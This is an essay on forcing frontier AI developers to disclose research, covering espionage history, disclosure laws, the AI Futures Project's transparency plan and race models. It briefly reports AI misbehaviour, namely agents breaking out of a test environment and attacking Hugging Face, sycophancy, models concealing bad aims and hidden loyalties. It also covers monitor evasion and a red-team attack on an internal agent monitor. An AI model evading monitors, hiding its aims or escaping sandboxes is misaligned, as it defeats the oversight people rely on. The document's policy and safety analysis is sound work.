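# Forcing AI developers to be transparent: espionage, enforcement and the risks of disclosure

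## What AI developers keep secret and what a mandate could open

Mandated transparency in AI means a legal or treaty duty to disclose information about AI systems and the work behind them. The duty falls mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep much of their work secret. California, New York and the European Union have adopted limited rules that require developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to officials. Other proposals go much further and would forbid most secrecy in AI research, through national law or an international treaty. Supporters hope such a ban would let outsiders judge dangers that only company staff can see today, and some expect it to remove the reason for spying. Critics expect it to force companies to give their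 work to rivals and hostile states, and doubt that anyone could enforce it.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online essay posted under the name GAA that cites work up to 2021, examines Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and what its success might mean for AI. It concludes that spying on AI projects would probably make a catastrophe more likely, because it narrows the leader's lead and breeds hostility between competitors. One commenter replied that there would be no espionage if there were no secrets, but added that someone might have to force developers to give up secrecy, even if all of them wanted to keep it.

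Another participant thought this a bad trade, because spying does harm by shrinking the leader's lead, and giving everything away shrinks it even more. Openness might reduce hostility between projects, but in this participant's view that would justify the smaller lead only if hostility were by far the largest danger. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that a lead makes a developer careful only if the developer knows about it. With perfect secrecy and no spies, nobody knows who is ahead, so a prudent project would assume that its rivals are at least level and spend as little on safety as it could justify.

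GAA answered by distinguishing secret achievements from secret techniques. The Manhattan Project hid both the existence of the bomb programme and the methods for building a bomb. In an AI race, by contrast, everyone might know which projects exist and roughly how capable their systems are, while the methods stay secret. Developers could then see the size of a lead without sending spies. The commenter asked how anyone would arrange "honest and credible disclosure" of such things, and the exchange ends there. Much of the later policy debate is an attempt to answer that question.

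The distinction is useful, but it does not identify facts that developers can always publish safely. GAA's essay relies on a mathematical model of technology races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which a narrow lead tempts developers to cut corners only when they know their relative positions. In that model, news of rivals' achievements reassures a leader who is far ahead but alarms one whose lead is narrow. Disclosing achievements can also reveal techniques. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the Manhattan Project from August 1945, left out key technical details, but Soviet engineers still used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

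### The kinds of secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. A thief has to copy them from a computer. Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for building or training models, are harder to protect because a researcher can memorise many of them and take them to a new employer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites high staff turnover as one way AI knowledge moves quickly between organisations and countries. Developers also keep secret where their training data came from, what they paid for it and how they filtered it.

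These three kinds of secret would help a rival catch up. Others matter more for judging the danger, including a model's capabilities, the results of safety tests and the record of incidents, such as a model's attempt to get around its controls. Security measures and plans fit neither group well. A description of a company's defences reassures the public but also helps thieves. Officials can learn what is coming from a training schedule, but competitors can also use it to decide when to speed up their own work.

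A company can let anyone download its model and still disclose little about how the model was built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were scored on flagship models with openly available weights, yet they averaged only 30 points. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also had open flagship models, averaged 81.

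Auditors in the table are third parties who assess AI systems and the companies that build them, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and they can work under confidentiality. Rivals and foreign states can read published information as soon as the public can, so the last column lists only what a mandate might require developers to send them directly. The periods in days and quarters come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or from a proposal in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The other entries are possibilities, most of which are not current law.

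| Secret | Public | Government | Auditors | Rivals and foreign states, beyond the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only if the developer releases them | Use of the model before release, without a copy | Use of the model while it is still internal | Rivals: use of internal models, under one proposal |
| Algorithmic secrets | Nearly all research, under the widest proposal | Confidential briefing on request | Full view inside a secured site | Nothing |
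| Training data | Main sources and size, at release | Detail on request | Detail on request | Nothing |
| Capabilities | Test scores at release; for internal models, at each major update or every 90 days | Computing figures in private reports | Relation to earlier models, before the public learns of it | Foreign states: notice under a treaty |
| Safety test results | Summary at release | Quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Full results, under a confidentiality agreement | Foreign states: summary under a treaty |
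| Incidents | Summary afterwards | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Full record at the next review | Foreign states: warning under a treaty |
| Security measures | Outline only | Detail through secure channels | Detail, and permission to attack the defences | Nothing |
| Plans and internal use | General summary every 90 days | Detailed report every 90 days | Answers to written questions | Nothing |

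### One unreleased model, several duties

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, shows how much these duties differ. Anthropic's staff used it widely within the company during the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models used internally like this for a developer's own sensitive work: AI research, engineering, producing training data and testing other models.

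According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed test scores before it released the model and reported a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also said that staff had become about four times as productive on average with the model's help, and that it had set aside 24 hours for safety tests before wide internal use. These disclosures cover achievements and procedure, so a competitor would learn from them that such a model is possible and roughly how good it is, but not how to train one.

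A law can require developers to disclose information to the government without making it public. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send state officials a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither that law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about an internal model a developer must disclose. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap, and they single out four disclosures as the most valuable for the least burden. A developer would state which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it will respond to them, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

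Auditors can test a developer's systems as well as read its reports. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, use their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Separately, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This kind of access addresses a weakness that Charnock and colleagues concede in their own scheme: outsiders who have only a report can hardly check it. They believe developers have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later hold the written record against them, but this deters developers only if someone eventually discovers the deception.

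Two further proposals would change who benefits from the model. Internal model transparency would give rival laboratories access to it while the company is still using it in-house. Total research transparency, proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would make nearly all the research behind the model public and protect only the weights. A legislator who votes for "transparency" about an internal model could therefore be voting to require a paragraph on a website or to publish the research used to build the model.

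What a mandate covers also depends on how it defines an internal model. Several earlier papers count a model as internally deployed only when the developer alone can use it. Under that definition, a duty covering internal models would end on the day of public release, even if the model kept writing training code for its successor. Charnock and colleagues define internal models by the work they do, so the duty would continue after release.

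### Why developers prefer secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A company that reveals how it divides its computing power may alert competitors to a new training run long before the resulting model appears, and describing how staff use a model can reveal a new way of working. The stakes are higher when the secret is a model capable of research, because a developer that keeps such a model to itself may be able to speed up its own work while others go without it.

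Companies also keep secrets to guard against theft and sabotage, but this justifies less secrecy than they sometimes suggest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations, such as monitors and automated filters. Publishing the training methods will generally expose no particular weakness, but publishing a monitor's design might help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it.

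Liability gives developers another reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues count on a written record to keep developers honest, but the prospect of liability gives company lawyers a reason to want less in writing. Disclosing training data carries a more immediate legal risk. Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources may be giving future plaintiffs evidence.

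Developers have a reason to hide the information outsiders most want, because it could damage their reputation. A company may not want to disclose that its models run for hours without supervision, or that its safeguards failed a test. Confidential review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a regulator can be as alarmed as the public. METR has warned that requiring companies to publish their findings may also lead them to investigate less thoroughly.

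The first two motives, competition and theft, are reasonable grounds for guarding weights, methods and the details of defences. They are much weaker grounds for hiding test results and incidents, which companies keep secret more because of embarrassment and legal exposure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar line. It grants that transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression and innovation, but holds that the industry is still immature enough to improve on one of these without giving up another. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, and they can describe a risk in general terms without weakening security, particularly when other models have already shown it. This is a persuasive argument for disclosing summaries, but not for a rule that would open the methods themselves.

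### How publication narrowed

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said that it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. In 2019, concerned about misuse, it released a smaller, weaker version of its language model GPT-2 before releasing the full model. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used to train it and the make-up of its training data. The company gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving these out.

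The index by Wan and colleagues covers the wider industry from that year on. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. The averages need some caution because much of the 2024 gain came from reports that companies wrote specially for the index, and the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Clearer evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

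As of 2026, the leading developers publish a lot about what their models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind routinely report scores on tests of software engineering and AI research when they release a model, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour. In the 2025 index, however, companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, so readers could not tell how much of a good result came from the model having already seen the questions. There is still no standard format for reporting on internal models.

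Many researchers expect AI laboratories to keep their most important models internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear opinion expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting could push towards openness. A company could relieve most of these pressures by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one.

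A mandate would thus go against both commercial interest and the recent trend. The case for one depends on three questions that commenters on GAA's essay left unsettled: whether a ban on secrecy would end espionage or shift it to whatever remained secret, whether anyone could enforce the ban on a company or state that preferred to hide, and how much harm the disclosures would do if everybody complied.

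## The case for ending research secrecy

The oldest version of the case concerned the atomic bomb. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Niels Bohr asked governments to create an "open world" in which every country would know about the others' technical projects, including their military preparations. Bohr was a Danish physicist who escaped to Britain in 1943 and then worked with the American-British atomic project. His letter quotes the memoranda in which he had urged the idea on American leaders since 1944, when he discussed it with President Roosevelt.

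Bohr did not think secrecy could contain the technology for long. The bomb project had turned out smaller than people might have expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive materials. He warned in 1945 that any country with a large industrial base might soon be able to build such weapons. The American head start was therefore temporary, and even a great advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

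Fear of being left behind had led several countries to start atomic research in secret, and after the war secrecy also distorted what governments believed about each other's actions and motives. Bohr concluded that openness had to come before arms control, because states would not agree to it until they trusted each other more, and they could not build that trust while they hid their work. The historian Finn Aaserud recounts in NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr refused for this reason to join the Stockholm appeal, a 1950 campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

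Bohr's 1945 memorandum called for universal access to scientific information and international control of every major technical enterprise, civilian or military. He thought inspectors could manage this because producing the explosive materials took a distinctive industrial effort, but he doubted that states would accept so much openness without a guarantee of common security. By 1948 he was urging the United States to offer mutual openness even if other states might refuse, because a refusal would suggest that those states lacked confidence in their own cause.

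Governments never tried the idea in the form Bohr proposed. The nearest later case is the Soviet Union between 1986 and 1989, when Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped open its nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to foreign scrutiny. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel credits these initiatives with helping to end the nuclear arms race. This gives Bohr's view some support, but Gorbachev was already seeking better relations with the West, so it is hard to tell how much the openness built trust and how much it resulted from trust that already existed. Letting foreigners examine a weapons programme is also a much smaller step than publishing weapon designs.

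### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, applies much of Bohr's reasoning to AI. It is a scenario built around Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", though the detailed design keeps somewhat more than the weights secret.

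It starts by separating two kinds of datacenter. Inference datacenters run finished models for customers, including chatbots, most AI agents and the models that control robots. These datacenters may run only approved models. A customer can send any request, but only a verified answer from the model may leave the datacenter, which should keep the weights inside.

Developers train new models and run experiments in research datacenters. The group considers these sites much more dangerous because someone could use them to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. AI systems that do AI research therefore run there too, under stricter controls. Technology companies would still own the datacenters, with several companies' buildings grouped on one campus. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make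 sure each company logged its work there.

The logs go into two internal databases, one opaque and one transparent. The opaque database holds material that no person may look at directly: model weights, the values a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings. Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, goes into the transparent database, which researchers on the campus can read. A separate public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, including what researchers do with the machines.

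Suppose a university researcher wants to know how a company trained its latest model to refuse dangerous requests. She could ask an AI system on the campus to search the internal database and write a short report. The report would leave through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second. Demand for that capacity would be high, so an auction would allocate it, but a copy of everything sent would also go into the free public database. The researcher could also buy computing time on the campus, run her own experiments on a half-trained model and watch its training progress, with the same access as the company's staff.

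### What the limit on outgoing data protects

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill one terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. A thief who controlled a whole channel carrying one megabyte a second could steal them in about 11.6 days. A thief who had to hide the theft in one per cent of the channel's traffic would need more than three years, although compressing the weights would shorten both times.

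The limit gives guards time to notice a theft, but the channel could still carry more than 30 terabytes in a year. The limit doesn't protect small secrets. The central idea of a new algorithm may fit in a few kilobytes, which would get out in a few thousandths of a second. The group doesn't want algorithms kept secret, but the confidential training settings are just as small, so their safety depends entirely on the barrier around the opaque database.

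The weights need other protection. Finished models have to be sent from the research datacenters to the inference datacenters over a much faster link, so a thief might attack that link or the inference datacenters themselves. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying out a storage device. Software would also have to separate confidential material from publishable material correctly every time, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

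One megabyte a second is ample for written material. It comes to about 86 gigabytes a day, or roughly one long book every second. It is far too little for complete datasets, so outsiders would have to pay for time on the campus to study them. The auction could also favour the wealthy. Everyone can read what is released, but a company might outbid its critics to delay a report that would embarrass it.

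### The alternatives the group considered

The group also considered three other regimes. It believes each would keep the weights secure and let the two governments verify a slowdown without trusting each other.

| Regime | What leaves the research site | New training runs | Can the public judge safety claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Yes | Very well |
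| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished models and the researchers themselves | Yes | Depends on the redactions |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only | Yes | No |
| Halt to large-scale research | Nothing, because the research has stopped | No | No new claims to judge |

Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors see the research inside a secured site, and both sides approve each report before it leaves. Researchers could still leak what they remember once they go home. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside. It also ends the reports, because someone could hide pieces of the model weights in a report's wording. Governments must then rely on auditors who can tell them almost nothing.

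A halt is simpler to inspect because officials would check declarations of computing power and visit buildings without needing to read any code. In the group's scenario, countries stop large-scale research for about six months in 2029 before resuming it under Plan A.

Publishing methods helps covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the treaty partners, but the group is more worried about bad regulation, which withholding methods makes more likely. It also doubts that secrecy would work well, since it roughly guesses that a good share of new methods would leak even under filtered transparency. Its main answer to leaks is to have regulators steer companies towards improvements that come from more computing power or huge collections of training exercises, because these spread less easily than ideas.

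Total transparency is also the hardest of the four regimes to reverse, which fits badly with the rest of Plan A. The plan calls for countries to destroy their newly built datacenters if the deal collapses, so that they don't resume the race with far more computing power than before, but they would have no way to take back the algorithms they had published in the meantime. One commenter argued that, with so much uncertainty about the right policy, governments should prefer plans they can amend later. This is a good reason to begin with filtered reports, since officials can publish the redacted passages later.

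### Better scrutiny and better rules

The group accepts these drawbacks mainly because it expects public evidence to improve regulation. If officials had to decide today which models were too dangerous, they could consult few experts with up-to-date information, and those experts would work for the companies being regulated. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, because each has a reason to expose a reckless competitor, but they would still share an interest in opposing rules for the whole industry. If developers published the evidence, anyone could examine a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

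Openness would also let more people do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Most people with the skills for this work are outside the leading companies and cannot study the newest models closely. An employee of METR writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that outside assessors currently have to justify each question in advance, so they can easily miss a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

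Some of this benefit does not require publishing methods. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Outside experts might have caught it, but they would mainly have needed to try the model before its release.

Regulators would also have to sort through the public evidence, because they could receive thousands of warnings and would need to know which ones matter. One commenter on *AI 2040* imagined academics emailing the American regulator because they suspect that an Indian model is more capable than its published training methods can explain. The same officials are also receiving complaints about bias in a European model, persuasive abilities in a Brazilian one and a computing cluster in the ocean that harms fish.

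Kokotajlo himself warned in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI system with bad aims might conceal them until it no longer had to. If so, the published record may contain no clear sign of the problem, however many people read it. More readers and experiments still improve the chances of finding one. The benefit is probably largest for the open-ended questions the METR employee describes, where nobody can yet list what a company should disclose. However, the group concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad.

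### Less reward for racing

The group thinks a leading developer's main advantage over its rivals is better algorithms. A company that had to share each discovery immediately would have less reason to hurry towards the next one.

The group gives the example of chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Researchers can read it for signs of trouble, and many would be sorry to lose it. But each company has a reason to explore models that reason in a form people cannot read, often called "neuralese", because a rival might do so first. Under total transparency, a company could see that no rival was seriously trying. It would also know that any advantage it gained from neuralese would pass straight to its competitors.

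This probably exaggerates how quickly an advantage would disappear. A company that makes a discovery can still be the first to use it, and it keeps its computing power, private data and customers. Total transparency would also make leads narrow and visible, which tempts developers to cut corners in the race model behind GAA's essay. It would reduce the danger only if the reward for winning shrank enough to offset that added temptation. This may be why Plan A does not rely on incentives alone but also has governments limit the pace of research directly, with transparency as a second layer of defence.

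Publication could also speed up research across the field. One critic of the plan pointed out that AI has advanced largely because researchers published their ideas. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design that OpenAI and Anthropic later used for their models. The critic would rather ban researchers from sharing new discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban might have some benefits, but that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

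*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a technology race to analyse a more selective kind of sharing. In the model, a country or company that is behind can agree not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

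In this bargain, the leader offers its knowledge. Under total transparency, the follower would already have everything published so far, so the leader could only threaten to withhold future discoveries. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes another game-theoretic analysis, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, which suggests that rival AI companies could slow down together if they had trust and transparency. But a company can learn that its rivals have slowed down without learning how they build their models.

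### Catching violations and hidden loyalties

Openness should make it harder to cheat at declared research sites. A company planning a forbidden training run would have to guess what checks thousands of strangers might carry out on its logs. It would probably find a small team of overworked auditors easier to fool. Outsiders could also complain about conduct that broke the spirit of a vague rule, as the METR employee notes in Planned Obsolescence, so regulators would not have to foresee every loophole.

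However, the public could check only what the auditors and their devices had recorded. Outsiders could not examine a training run that a company kept out of the logs, or a covert project elsewhere. Total transparency therefore lets many more people check the records, but governments must first make the monitoring reliable.

Public records might also expose hidden loyalties, which are aims that a company or government secretly trains into a model. A model that advises an army, for example, might favour the company that built it. The group claims that total transparency would almost eliminate this threat, because anyone could trace how a model acquired its values. The American and Chinese governments would have to collude to hide something. But under filtered transparency, the American auditors might share a political bias that American companies had put into their models, and the Chinese auditors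 might be too busy to notice it or might not care.

This is a strong objection to relying on auditors alone, but the group claims more than its design can support. A significant part of the training data stays in the opaque database, and training data is an obvious place to plant a hidden loyalty. Outsiders could still run experiments on the model, but an experiment would reveal the loyalty only if it happened to trigger it.

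### Less concentration of power

Advocates of open AI warned about secret models well before Plan A. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that when people produce and receive information through a powerful proprietary model, whoever controls it can shape their beliefs and censor what they see. It also warned that regulation could leave such models in the hands of a few large companies.

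The AI Futures Project would address this by helping others catch up. Publishing the core algorithms would show companies in other countries how to build comparable models, and the slower pace of research would give them time to do so. People could then switch suppliers if a company or government tried to manipulate them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI would become more like food with an ingredient label, and that many similar products would compete for customers.

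Countries and companies with more computing power would keep much of their advantage even if methods were published. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could no longer download such models and run them on their own machines. Most AI use would pass through datacenters that governments can monitor. One critic argued that the plan's privacy protections cover only a small part of this use, and that governments could easily drop them after signing.

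Kokotajlo answered that surveillance could be even worse under most of the alternatives, and that power shared among several governments is much less dangerous than power held by a single dictator. The comparison seems right but modest. Plan A might replace a handful of dominant companies with a larger group of companies under a few powerful governments, and much would depend on how well those governments restrained one another.

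### Who decides what is too dangerous

The same critic objected that Plan A is only half of a deal. It explains in detail how governments would observe each other's AI research and how each could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement failed, a threat the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. But it contains almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before reaching that point. In the scenario, countries prohibit a training practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

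The critic thought governments would be reluctant to sign such an agreement. A country joining Plan A would expose a growing part of its economy to destruction by its main rival without knowing how the two would resolve a dispute. The critic asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Treaties and constitutions normally restrict how the parties may use their power, and the World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes.

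Disagreements would also be likely. Radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether a new training method was dangerous. The critic also suspected that the lack of a procedure was no accident, because any that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose something better, and said that even a loose agreement would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make the agreement harder to get signed. Kokotajlo's argument that a loose deal would be better than none is reasonable, but he does not explain why two suspicious governments would accept one.

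In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compared Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly without a single detailed treaty. Under Plan A, hundreds of American and Chinese officials would similarly talk every day. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely under pressure. But the wartime allies kept the atomic bomb secret from each other, despite Bohr's advice, and Kokotajlo mentioned that the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project at the time. The alliance managed without openness about the most dangerous technology of the war, whereas Plan A depends on that kind of openness.

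The group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. The METR employee would welcome total research transparency but calls it "a very tall order" in Planned Obsolescence. She expects that governments will have to settle for a more limited regime based on outside audits.

### Sharing models instead of methods

Internal model transparency, a narrower proposal from 2026, would give rival laboratories access to models still in internal use. It would not require governments to agree on which research is dangerous, and the rivals would not receive the weights or learn how the developer trained its model.

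The proposal is meant to make recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, less profitable. In its hypothetical example, Google DeepMind concentrates on science, and its model, Gemini, earns an A for scientific research but only a B minus for coding. Anthropic concentrates on coding and raises its model, Claude, to an A minus in coding. It then uses Claude to build a new version that earns an A plus in science, overtaking DeepMind in its speciality because Anthropic had the better tool for AI research.

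Under the proposal, DeepMind could combine the same coding model with its own superior scientific data and build the better scientific model. Anthropic would have paid for the coding model but gained no access to DeepMind's data. Each lab would therefore have a reason to let others develop the best research tools and to spend its own money on advantages it could keep. The author expects this to slow AI development without any rule limiting its speed.

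Companies seem to want to keep such tools from their rivals. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's direct access to its models because OpenAI staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. The duty could also improve safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the proposal, a model that OpenAI had kept for internal research led the attack, and safety teams at other companies might have found its problems earlier if they had been able to test it.

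A country could adopt this duty without an international treaty. The author argues that a law covering only American laboratories would still slow the main race, though it would also reduce the American lead over China. The duty may be harder to enforce than it looks, because checking that rivals can use the model would not be enough. The author recognises that a laboratory might give them a weakened version or charge an absurd price. To confirm that rivals were getting the same model, an inspector would have to see what the laboratory's own staff were using, and the author acknowledges that the American government does not yet have the technical capacity to verify rules on internal use.

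Laboratories would also still have some reason to build better coding models, which bring in a lot of revenue. The author's most serious concession is that the proposal would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. Having more companies near the front would also make a slowdown harder to agree on. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for when AI systems will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, the initial acceleration could use up much of the time in which the weaker incentives were supposed to take effect.

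## The case for letting developers keep secrets

Defenders of secrecy want to avoid a close race between many companies, mainly because it would leave developers less time for safety. A developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a new system, or run it with safeguards that slow it down, and still finish first. If a rival is only a week behind, the developer may lose its lead by pausing. A law that forces the leader to publish its methods helps the rival catch up, and so leaves the leader less time to spend on safety.

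Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines that developers need six months to finish and test a way of controlling an advanced AI, and that they can start only when the rest of the system works. While a careful team does this work, a less careful one might overtake it. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safeguards. Some safeguards might also make the AI less useful. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

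A developer with a lead can take more care, but it won't necessarily do so. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an observation by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put the argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

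The danger depends only on s, the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ shows how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is low, a weak team that cuts corners can easily overtake a stronger one that takes precautions, but when µ is high, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners gains a weak team little.

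The choices also depend on what the teams know. The table gives the safety level for any number of teams, n, when each makes its best response to the others. Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the second team. The formulas in the last column apply to two teams when µ is at least 1 + e.

| Capabilities that a team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | Chance of disaster with two teams |
|---|---|---|
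| None, not even its own | s = µ/(en) | 0 |
| Only its own | s = c/(en − e + 1) | (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| Everyone's | s = Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is. A highly capable team will probably win anyway, so taking fewer precautions would mostly add to the risk that its own AI fails.

When capabilities are public, the leader has to consider whether the team just behind it will try to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to slightly below s − Δ, which gives it roughly an s − Δ chance of building an AI that works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking is therefore better for it when s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e. If the leader raises its safety above Δ/e, it gives the second team a reason to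 overtake it by lowering its safety.

### An example with two teams

Suppose that e is 1 and µ is 2, and that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.2. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, A's lead of 0.3 allows it a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

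Now suppose that B's capability is only 0.5. If A cannot see this, it makes the same choice as before and still runs a 25 per cent risk. If A can see it, its lead of 1 lets it choose complete safety. Learning a rival's capability is therefore very valuable to a developer that is far ahead, but very harmful in a close race.

With private information, the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have is 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) when µ is below 1 + e. With no information, the average is 1 − µ/(2e) when µ is below 2e.

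| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, but a policy could hardly bring it about. Armstrong and his co-authors thought it described AI research in 2013 quite well, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now test their own models constantly, so their position is closer to the private-information case.

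Private information is safer than public information in two of the four rows. Under private information, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires every team to be weak, while under public information it arises when the top two teams are close in capability. With two teams, as µ grows, the danger from a weak winner shrinks with the square of µ, but the danger from a close race shrinks only in proportion to µ. Secrecy about capabilities therefore helps most when capability matters much more than recklessness.

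A duty to publish methods would reveal who was ahead and also reduce Δ. If Δ fell to zero, the formula would give a safety level of zero and a certain disaster. This is the strongest result in favour of secrecy, but it is an extreme case, because developers with the same methods would still differ in computing power and data. The model also leaves out any safety benefit from publication, such as outside researchers finding a flaw before the winner finishes.

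### When a close race is safer

Each team in this model makes only one choice before the race ends. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study a longer race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand the risks better.

A state that is far behind usually waits, because even a reckless attempt would have little chance of success. A state may also wait if it could tolerate its rival's victory. The danger comes from a fairly capable state that is behind a bitter enemy, because it is unlikely to win by being careful. If that state catches up, it no longer needs to gamble on a technology it barely understands, and the risk to both states falls.

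Publishing methods might therefore make a race safer by letting a desperate rival catch up with the leader. But it could also give a state that had no chance of winning, and would otherwise have waited, just enough of a chance to make gambling worthwhile. The second effect is a serious worry for AI, because a state with all the leader's methods but much less computing power might become capable and still be behind.

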